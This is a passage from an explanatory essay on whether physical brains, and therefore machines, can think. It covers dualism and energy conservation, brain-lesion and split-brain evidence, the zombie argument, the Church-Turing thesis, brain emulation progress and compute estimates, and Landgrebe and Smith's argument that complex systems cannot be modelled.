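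Pitts, a philosopher of physics, gives the reply a more exact form. In modern physics, conservation applies to each small region separately:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

Here ρ is the energy per unit of volume at a point, and J describes the flow of energy. The equation means that energy at a point can increase only if energy flows in from neighboring points. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws correspond to uniformities in nature. Energy is conserved at a place and time if and only if the laws there are not changing with time. A soul that acted on a brain would break that uniformity in the brain while it acted, so energy would not be conserved there during that time, although it would still be conserved elsewhere.

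Anyone who insists that energy is conserved inside a thinking brain has already assumed that no soul acts on it. Pitts remarks that experiments on steam engines would be relevant only if someone had believed that souls act on steam engines. The energy involved could also be tiny. Nineteenth-century writers compared the mind to a finger on a trigger, which releases far more energy than it supplies.

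*How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (Cucu and Pitts, 2019) argues that dualists cannot hold both that the soul acts and that energy is conserved. Pitts also finds that general relativity gives Leibniz's objection some force, because Einstein's equations resist certain outside influences, though not very strongly. He does not claim that dualism is true or even plausible. He concludes that if any scientists have the evidence against souls that move bodies, they are neuroscientists.

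### What happens when surgeons change the brain

The best-known case in the study of memory is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. He had had epilepsy since he was ten, and drugs did not control it. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he could keep information in mind for only about 30 seconds. In hospital he did not recognise the staff who looked after him several times a day.

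His intelligence survived. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies. He could also learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* cautions against reading too much into this, because he received spoken instructions every time and could use them while he worked.

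One patient proves little, because he might have been unusual. But *Neuroanatomical and psychological considerations in temporal lobe epilepsy* reports that Scoville and Milner studied other people who had had similar operations, and that memory seemed to suffer more when the surgeon had removed more of the hippocampus. Researchers are more confident still when they find two groups of patients, each of which fails a task the other can do. This makes it hard to argue that the damage made everyone worse at everything.

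Other surgeons treated epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing these split-brain patients in the 1960s. If a word appeared briefly on the left of the screen, only the right half of the brain received it, and in most people the left half controls speech. The patient would say he had seen nothing, yet pick out the named object with his left hand. In a later test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. He chose a picture of a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

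This result is odd if a single, undivided soul sees both pictures and moves both hands. It is less clear whether the operation divides consciousness itself. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients who had undergone it could say where something had appeared anywhere in view and point to it with either hand, but could not compare things on opposite sides.

Surgeons can also stimulate the brain directly. Wilder Penfield, who operated on awake patients in Montreal, could make a patient's hand move by applying a current to the surface of the brain. Patients told him that he, not they, had moved it. Penfield never found a spot where the current made someone decide something, and late in life he took this as a reason to believe that the mind is separate from the brain. In a 2009 study of seven patients, however, Michel Desmurget and colleagues found that stimulating the parietal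 cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave some patients a strong desire to move a limb or to speak. With more current, they believed they had done so, although their muscles had not moved. These findings make Penfield's argument much weaker, although a defender could still say that an urge is not a decision.

Anaesthetics affect the whole mind at once. Propofol, one of the most common, strengthens the signals that nerve cells use to inhibit one another. As the dose rises, patients grow drowsy, stop answering and finally stop reacting even to surgery. Most wake with nothing to report, whereas one might expect them to describe what they had been thinking about if the soul did the thinking and needed the brain only to speak and move. They may have forgotten, though, since some patients under anaesthesia will squeeze a hand on request, if the anaesthetist has kept the muscle relaxant out of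 that arm, and remember nothing of it later.

Engineers can now also read words from the brain. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a 45-year-old man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of motor neurone disease. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the movements of speech. As he tried to talk, a computer turned the signals into words from a vocabulary of 125,000 and spoke them aloud. Over about eight months it got 97.5 per cent of the words right, with help from a language model. The result shows that brain activity carries nearly everything needed to work out what he was about to say. But the electrodes picked up commands to the mouth, a late stage in speaking, so the result does not show where the sentence came from.

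### The brain as a receiver

A dualist can accept all of these findings. Damaging a radio distorts the music, even though the orchestra is not inside the radio. The American psychologist William James argued similarly in an 1898 lecture that the brain might transmit thought, as a prism transmits light, and that evidence of a close connection between brain and mind could not show that the brain produces thought. Dembski's comparison of human inspiration to a radio broadcast belongs to the same tradition.

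The comparison to a radio explains losses well, since Molaison's soul might have remembered every nurse and been unable to get the memories through. It works less well when damage changes what a person wants, because a broken radio crackles or goes silent rather than reading the news in a clear voice with different opinions.

In 2003, two American neurologists described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had begun to feel sexual urges towards children. He had a large tumour pressing on the front of his brain. The urges disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew. A defender of the receiver view can point out that the man knew his behaviour was wrong, so perhaps his conscience was intact and he had only lost the means to act on it. But people with a form of dementia that attacks the frontal and temporal lobes often stop caring about their families' feelings and see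 nothing wrong with that. A pianist at a damaged piano can still hear the wrong notes, whereas these patients' sense of what is wrong seems to have changed along with their brains.

The defender can answer that in this life a soul knows itself only through the brain, so it cannot notice the fault. This is consistent, but then no case of brain damage could distinguish the receiver view from physicalism, because both predict the same effects. The more the defender attributes to the brain, including memory, concern for others and awareness of one's own faults, the harder it is to say what the soul contributes.

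The idea that the brain receives signals from a soul can also be tested by looking for the signal, as an engineer can detect a broadcast arriving at an aerial. If the soul sends anything to the brain, then somewhere nerve cells must fire, or fail to fire, in a way that earlier physical events do not explain. Nobody has found such a place, but living human brains have not been measured finely enough to rule one out, particularly if the influence is small. Physicalism still seems the better explanation to me, because it accounts for the effects of the same injuries without a signal that no one has detected, but a dualist can reasonably wait for better instruments.

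Even if the receiver theory were correct, it would leave open whether a suitably built machine could also receive a mind, as Turing's reply to the theologians does.

### The hard problem and zombies

The most widely discussed objection to physicalism today concerns consciousness, and it requires neither a soul nor a gap in the brain's physical causes. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems of consciousness from the "hard" problem. The easy problems are to explain how the brain tells colours apart, directs attention or reports what it has detected. They may take a century to solve, but scientists know what a solution would look like, because each is about how a system does something. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. A complete account of how the brain detects red light and produces the word "red" would still seem to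 leave out why seeing red feels like anything.

In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything physical theory can teach about colour vision. When she leaves the room and first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. If so, the physical facts she knew were not all the facts. One reply is that Mary gains an ability, such as imagining red, rather than a new fact. Another is that she meets a fact she already knew in a new way.

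Chalmers's own best-known argument uses zombies. A philosopher's zombie is an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person that has no experiences at all. Nobody claims that zombies exist. The argument is about whether they could:

1. We can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.
2. If we can conceive of such a world without contradiction, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, then the physical facts do not guarantee consciousness.
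4. So physicalism is false.

Some physicalists deny premise 1 and say that the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction, just as the idea of a largest prime number does. Others deny premise 2. They say that people could once imagine water without H₂O, but because water is H₂O, there could never have been one without the other, and consciousness and brain activity may be related in the same way. Chalmers replies that the cases differ, because people were imagining something that merely looked and tasted like water, whereas anything that feels like pain is pain. Philosophers remain divided.

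Even if zombies are possible, the zombie argument doesn't support the claim that machines could never match human abilities. Your zombie twin has a brain physically identical to yours but no consciousness, yet it talks as you do, does your job and complains about the hard problem of consciousness. The argument works only if physical processes are enough to produce all that behaviour, which contradicts the claim about machines.

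Chalmers rejects physicalism about consciousness but sees no conflict between that view and human-level AI. In a 2010 essay on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half. He also thinks that a machine organised like a brain would be conscious, but his estimate does not depend on that. Philosophers who disagree about consciousness often agree about behaviour. Nahmias (2011), answering a question from a member of the public, saw no reason in principle why a machine could not reproduce all human behaviour, and thought that such a machine would have a mind. His colleague Allen Stairs doubted that behaving the right way is enough for consciousness, but agreed that the right kind of machine could be conscious.

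The reply to people who expect AI to stay weak can therefore rely on much less than the full closure argument. It needs only the claim that physical processes in the body are enough to produce what people say and do. It does not need the premise that thoughts cause speech or the premise about double causes, and it leaves open whether experience is physical. Physicalists, epiphenomenalists and Chalmers all accept the claim.

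Only people who think a soul changes what a person says must reject the claim that the brain does the thinking. They may be right, but their view predicts that a soul affects how nerve cells fire. If they are wrong, humans show that matter can prove theorems and plan wars, though whether a computer could carry out the same processes is a separate question.

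## From a physical brain to a thinking machine

Even if the brain does all the thinking, it does not follow that a computer could do the same. A kidney is physical too, and a computer can model the flow of blood through it, but the patient will still need dialysis. Someone who wants to get from a physical brain to a thinking computer has to argue for more than the first of these premises:

1. Physical processes in the body are enough to produce what people say and do.
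2. A computer could simulate those processes closely enough to say and do similar things.
3. People can get the measurements and the hardware for such a simulation.

The kidney is a poor comparison in one respect, because it produces clean blood, which no program can supply. As far as capability goes, the brain produces signals to the muscles, and a computer that works out the right signals can send them to a loudspeaker or a robot arm. That makes premise 2 worth taking seriously but does not show that it is true. Landgrebe and Smith's main objection is that nobody could ever obtain an adequate mathematical model of a living mind.

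Simulating a brain is also only one route to machine intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence without a designer, and engineers could use search or training to repeat that. They could also do the same work by quite different means, as IBM did with the chess computer Deep Blue. Only the simulation route depends on premise 2.

### Three claims about what computers can do

People often defend premise 2 by citing the Church-Turing thesis. The philosopher John Searle, better known as a critic of thinking machines, wrote in 1992 that the possibility of simulating a brain follows "trivially" from the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that this inference conflates quite different claims.

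The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the 1930s, is about what people can calculate. At the time, a "computer" was a clerk who did sums by rote. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can get any answer that a clerk could get with pencil and paper by following exact instructions, without any insight. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and it can run any program that an ordinary computer can run.

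Logicians generally accept the Church-Turing thesis, partly because several different definitions of rote calculation turned out to cover the same functions. Turing thought that every argument for it was ultimately an appeal to intuition, while Saul Kripke and others have argued that it can be proved. To refute it, someone would have to find a rote method that a clerk could follow and a Turing machine could not. A brain that did not work by rote would not be a counterexample, so the thesis cannot settle whether a computer could simulate a brain.

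According to the physical version of the thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function that any machine can compute. This is false if "machine" includes every machine we can imagine. Imagine a computer that takes one minute for its first step, half a minute for its second, a quarter of a minute for its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it would finish infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could run any program and report whether the program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for every program.

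If "machine" includes only what the laws of physics allow, the physical version is an unproved conjecture. The logician Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that it holds for machines that meet four conditions, which among other things limit how small their parts are and how fast signals travel. But István Németi and his colleagues have described a computer that would not be covered by Gandy's proof because it would exploit the way gravity slows time. They say this computer conflicts with no accepted scientific principle. If someone built one that worked, the physical version would be false.

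The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is broader still, because it covers every finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could simulate any such system perfectly. He pointed out that an ordinary digital computer could not, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously, while the computer works in discrete steps. He suggested a quantum computer instead but did not prove that it would be enough. A weaker version of the principle requires only that an ordinary computer can simulate the system to whatever accuracy we specify.

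That version is also a conjecture, and a physical process that no program could even approximate would refute it. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation allows such a process from a computable starting point, but nobody knows whether a starting point like theirs can occur in nature.

Premise 2 requires much less than the full principle. It covers only what happens in brains and bodies, and the computation need only be accurate enough to produce similar behaviour. The parts of the brain that scientists understand best seem to be computable. For example, Huxley solved the equations for the squid's nerve impulse on a hand-cranked calculator, which is close to a clerk's method.

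### Continuous, noisy and quantum brains

Turing answered the objection from continuity in the nervous system by imagining a smoothly varying calculating machine that someone asks for the value of π. A digital computer could imitate it convincingly by choosing at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with 3.14 the most likely. The same reply works for nerve cells because they are noisy. Their ion channels open and close partly at random, and an impulse that reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell, often fails to get across. A voltage difference far smaller than this noise cannot reliably carry information, so a simulation can usually round it off.

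Noise is a separate difficulty, because no program can compute a truly random sequence. Philosophers disagree about whether this refutes the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The limit makes little difference to what a simulation can do, since engineers can connect a source of random numbers to the computer. The simulation will then do something the person might well have done, though perhaps not what she actually did.

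A 2009 essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, makes a better objection. It grants that some of the brain's fine detail may be noise but says that nobody knows which. It adds that if the mind is a computation, small errors might add up to wildly different behaviour, as they can when a processor makes occasional mistakes. A physicist who commented on the essay replied that neurons are too noisy for exact biological accuracy to matter. He has a point, since people can still think when they are tired or have had a glass of wine. But leaving a whole class of chemical signals out of a model differs from adding a little noise, and only experiments can show which omissions are harmless.

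An ordinary computer can simulate quantum effects, but the time and memory required can grow exponentially with the number of particles. A quantum computer would avoid much of this growth. The problem arises only if thinking depends on delicate quantum states, which do not last long in warm, wet tissue. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that they would vanish from nerve cells within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second. Roger Penrose makes the more radical proposal that the brain uses quantum processes no computer could simulate, and he bases it mainly on Gödel's theorem.

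Some questions about physical systems are provably uncomputable. In 2015, Toby Cubitt and his colleagues showed that no general procedure can determine whether certain idealised quantum materials have a gap above their lowest energy level. It may still be possible to simulate these materials. A computer can run any program step by step, even though no general method can determine whether a given program will ever stop. Similarly, a computer might simulate a brain for a day without being able to answer every question about what that brain would eventually do.

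### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses brain simulation to argue that human-level AI is coming:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating a machine means simulating its inner workings in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Events that might prevent emulation include a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

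Chalmers supports premise 2 partly by claiming that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like. This claim is close to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, so the support depends on an unproved conjecture. Penrose would reject the premise, and so would the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain follows explicit rules. Chalmers answers that neither gives a reason to think engineers could not build a device that uses the same physical processes as the brain. This reply keeps the conclusion about AI but gives up the claim that a digital computer would be enough.

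Searle accepts that a computer could simulate the brain but denies that the result would have a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. He argues that machines with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The objection he takes most seriously is to premise 1. If something non-physical affects how the brain behaves, and nobody can copy it, human-level AI may be impossible. He sees little evidence for such an influence but does not consider the matter settled.

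Emulation also bears on the claim that machines can never hold human values. An accurate emulation of a kind and honest woman would presumably act as she would, including by keeping her promises. People who think conscience comes from the soul should expect the emulation to behave worse than she does, however accurate it is. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) mentions the hope that AI systems built like human brains would be easier to align.

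### How far brain modelling has come

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would remember the holiday or say that it could not.

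The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections, called a connectome, in 1986. More than three decades later, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, though by 2025 models based on the connectome could reproduce particular behaviours. Part of the difficulty is that a connectome shows which cells touch and how often, but not how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning.

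Mapping the fruit fly's brain was a much bigger job. Researchers cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photographed each slice with an electron microscope and used AI to trace the cells from slice to slice. Hundreds of scientists and volunteers then corrected the mistakes. The map, published in 2024, shows a female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

Philip Shiu and his colleagues in Kristin Scott's laboratory at Berkeley turned this map into a working model. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes it in detail. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total reaches a threshold and starts again. The map supplies the number of contacts between cells, but the researchers gave every neuron the same threshold because nobody can measure each one's.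 When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting cells, activity spread through the network to the neuron that extends the proboscis, and real flies extend theirs when they find something sweet. The researchers also tested the model's predictions by activating particular neurons in living flies, and some were right.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. These lifelike movements are weak evidence that the model works as a fly's brain does. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although roundworms have no legs. The researchers called their creation "biologically meaningless".

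In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, and within days programmers had connected simulations of it to video games such as Doom. The programmers chose which neurons would fire the gun, as IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* points out. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" after examining a similar demonstration with the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that the demonstration's author had trained it heavily on one song and that it did not carry over to others.

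Larger brains are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations that approach the human brain in size, but these use greatly simplified neurons, and nobody has a synapse-by-synapse map of a human brain to base them on. Nor has anyone recorded each impulse from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace.

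The State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. These are the hopes of people who work in the field, which has disappointed before. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion, inherited goals from an earlier Swiss project, and several proved harder to reach than expected.

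### The brain's operations per second

Another way to compare brains with computers is to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do a brain's work. If each of the 86 billion neurons has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, there are roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all. Suppose that a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, and that a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to work out the effect of one impulse at one synapse. Multiplying these gives:

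- Low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second
- High estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found this range plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that there was an under 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹.

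Other estimates are far higher. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their figures as 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a network of firing neurons, 10²² with detailed electrical activity and 10²⁵ with the cells' chemistry as well. These are larger partly because copying how a brain works can take more arithmetic than matching its results.

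xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis started in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together can perform about 10²⁰ operations per second at peak. Some newer centres are larger. That peak is 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ and 100 times the figure for a network of firing neurons. Simulating the brain's detailed electrical activity would take 100 times as much computing power as Colossus had at the start, and including the brain's chemistry would take 100,000 times as much.

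The comparison suggests that raw speed is no longer an obvious obstacle, unless a machine has to copy the brain's fine detail. It does not show that computers can think, because Carlsmith assumes from the start that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task a brain can do. It also leaves out the software, which may be very hard to create. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier needed about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and about 10¹⁹ to learn how. Memory can run short as well. Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

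### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's second argument does not require anyone to copy a brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did this, then we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers reasons that engineers should be able to produce the same result much faster than evolution did, because they have foresight and evolution had none. To make the argument clearer, he adds to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Many religious people will then reject premise 1. The Catholic Church, for example, allows its members to believe that the human body evolved but teaches that God creates each soul directly.

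Sceptics who accept evolution can question premise 2, because evolution may have produced intelligence only through extraordinary luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a billion billion, its inhabitants would find that evolution had produced them, so our existence is little evidence of how hard the process was. Crows and octopuses are some evidence against luck, since their last common ancestor with us was a much simpler animal and they became good at solving problems separately. But neither came close to human abilities such as algebra, so the last step to human intelligence may have been the improbable one.

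Training an AI model resembles evolution in that nobody designs the result. Training is more efficient in one way, because it calculates which small changes will improve the score, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. But language models learn from text written by intelligent beings, so their success is only partial evidence that engineers could produce intelligence from scratch, as evolution did.

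### The same work by other means

In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov looked at very few and relied on his sense of which moves were promising. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue without knowing how his brain produced that sense, much as aircraft designers built planes without copying birds' feathers.

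Most of today's AI systems owe more to this approach than to neuroscience, even though engineers call their networks "neural". The State of Brain Emulation Report compares them to glass crystals that imitate the sparkle of a diamond, to explain why scientists who study the brain need something else. Such imitations are still perfectly good for many purposes.

This approach proves only one capability at a time, which weakens it as an argument. Deep Blue could not play draughts or run a shop, and its success at chess did not guarantee a comparable shortcut for either. People would have to build and test machines to find out whether they can cover the whole range of human tasks in this way. But the approach requires no theory of the mind, since even a dualist who believes that Kasparov's soul chose his moves can accept that Deep Blue beat him.

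## Whether living minds are too complex to model

Someone can believe that the brain does all the thinking and still hold that no computer will ever match it. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defended this view in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which reached a second edition in 2025. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they restate the argument and answer objections to it. They describe their position as a version of strict materialism, and it does not rely on a soul.

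Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, a human body living in natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can ever obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will ever be generally intelligent.

The argument does not depend on how fast computers are, because its proponents think a faster computer without the right model would still get the wrong answer.

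In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings and never settles into balance. Its parts keep affecting one another, several physical forces act in it at once, and its behavior depends on its context. The range of states it can be in also changes over time. A mechanical watch may have hundreds of parts, but it is only complicated, because a few equations describe how it runs. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex, which is surprising, since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can model complex systems partially and for limited purposes, so the dispute is about whether partial models are enough for intelligence.

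They argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, since a drug that disturbs only part of the brain's activity can badly disturb a person's thinking. Some disturbances do have this effect, but Henry Molaison still had an above-average IQ after losing much of his hippocampus on both sides.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The mathematical core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one example of it, watched for long enough, gives the same average as many examples observed at a single moment. Someone who rolls a die 6,000 times and a crowd of 6,000 people who each roll once will both get an average close to 3.5. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is:

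lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time in one history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. The two can differ when a system has separate regions and never leaves the one it starts in. If a hiker might start in either of two valleys and can never cross between them, we will learn about only one valley even if we follow her for years.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6.

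- Average factor over all players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05
- Typical factor for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, yet a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. One win and one loss, in either order, turn £100 into £90. After 100 rounds with 50 wins, £100 has shrunk to about 52 pence, although the average over all possible players is about £13,150. A few very lucky players pull the average up. A player who wins 65 of the 100 rounds finishes with about £480,000.

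Someone who took the gamble because of the average would probably lose nearly all her money. But these few lines of arithmetic are a complete model of a non-ergodic process, so the example does not show that such processes are impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. Its odds never change, whereas they think life has no fixed odds to discover. Premise 3 depends on this further claim, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not prove.

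### Learning from a changing world

Whether the odds are fixed matters for machine learning, because training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples:

average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of n inputs, yᵢ is the right output for it, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from yᵢ. Machine learning theory guarantees that a low error on enough examples will carry over to new cases, but the guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source with the same probabilities. A model trained on the loans a bank made before 2020 might predict defaults well until a pandemic closes restaurants that had always paid on time.

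Landgrebe and Smith believe that human life is always like this. Two people in conversation keep changing the context and their own intentions, so no collection of past conversations is an adequate sample of future ones. They also say that no suitable training data could ever exist for the practical skills people use without thinking.

They are right that the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, but a model without a guarantee may still work. They predict that machines will fail on word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because most long messages people send to chatbots are new and the replies usually make sense. They presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, but they would need to say how to recognise it. Much of their paper attacks the tests developers cite as evidence of progress, though they admit that flawed tests do not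 prove AGI impossible.

Some defenders of AI reply by citing a 1989 theorem that a neural network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network could reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not guarantee that training on limited data would find this network. The theorem also assumes a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, and they think neither assumption holds in the real world. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the theorem as a proof that AGI is possible, but it does not show that training will fail.

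### Why "the brain is physical" does not answer them

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical, but they make three objections to the argument that a computer could therefore simulate it.

First, they say that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, on which the argument relies, is an unproved conjecture. Second, a simulation needs the right equations and the right starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They claim that nobody will ever supply all this, though they don't deny that a computer given it could work out what the brain does next. Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

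Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that, under certain conditions, complexity could prevent us from ever explaining higher-level phenomena in lower-level terms, even if physicalism were true. They thus separate what the mind is from what people can work out about it.

A brain contains about 10²⁶ particles, which rules out copying it particle by particle, but a simulation that only has to produce similar behaviour could presumably leave out most of that detail.

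The objection about a single history is the weakest, because every intelligent person has only one history and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. Suppose engineers simulated a woman's brain exactly and connected it to a camera and a loudspeaker. The simulation could not forecast next year's election or its own thoughts next Tuesday, but neither could she, and it could still answer her emails and do her accounts.

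### Does intelligence need an adequate model?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, replies in detail to the first edition of the book. He thinks that Landgrebe and Smith have confused the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems adequately with the claim that no such method can exist. They assert the second, but he finds evidence only for the first.

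In the book, Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would break the laws of physics, and mention Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport points out that they have no comparable proof about complex systems. They say that no existing form of mathematics can model the nervous system, which leaves room for new forms. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a new form would take a discovery greater than calculus, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

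Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper does not settle whether the obstacle is one of principle or only a practical one. They say both that no machine will ever achieve AGI and that the models are unobtainable "in practice". Even a practical obstacle could be serious. If the necessary mathematics were 500 years away, there would be little point in working on AGI alignment today.

Rapaport's more important reply is that a machine may not need such a model. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results drift exponentially away from reality. That is a problem for anyone who makes one long forecast without updating it. Weather forecasts drift too, so forecasters restart them from new measurements several times a day.

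A cyclist on a windy day cannot predict the next gust, but she stays upright by correcting her balance after each one. Autopilots do something similar in turbulent air, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe as one of the simplest complex systems. The two could fairly answer that an autopilot has a fixed course to keep, while the aim of a conversation keeps shifting. But that leaves open how much a machine can do by noticing and correcting its errors, and engineers can find out only by building one and trying it.

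Landgrebe and Smith also set a standard that people do not meet. They say self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not perfect, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Landgrebe and Smith also worry that a machine with an inadequate model of language might answer a desperate cry for help with a routine question, but a tired person on an emergency line might do the same.

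People live in the same non-ergodic world as machines and manage reasonably well. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and define intelligence partly by this ability. They say the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". This is hard to accept, because everyone has had years of childhood and has inherited a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Evolution also produced intelligence without a mathematical model of a mind, so such a model isn't necessary.

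They can reply that evolution produced living bodies, not computer programs. But as materialists they should then explain what a living brain does that no program could do. Saying that nobody has a model of it isn't enough, because in 1950 nobody knew how to write a program that could read handwriting, yet such programs were possible.

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, there will never be an AGI to align. But their argument gives little reassurance about machines that fall short of AGI. Rapaport remarks that even an AGI that could not understand a pun might still rule the world. Landgrebe and Smith themselves stress that good results in training guarantee nothing once circumstances change, so a company that let a machine short of AGI run a power grid would have good reason to worry about what it might do in an unprecedented storm. Preventing such failures is part of alignment research.

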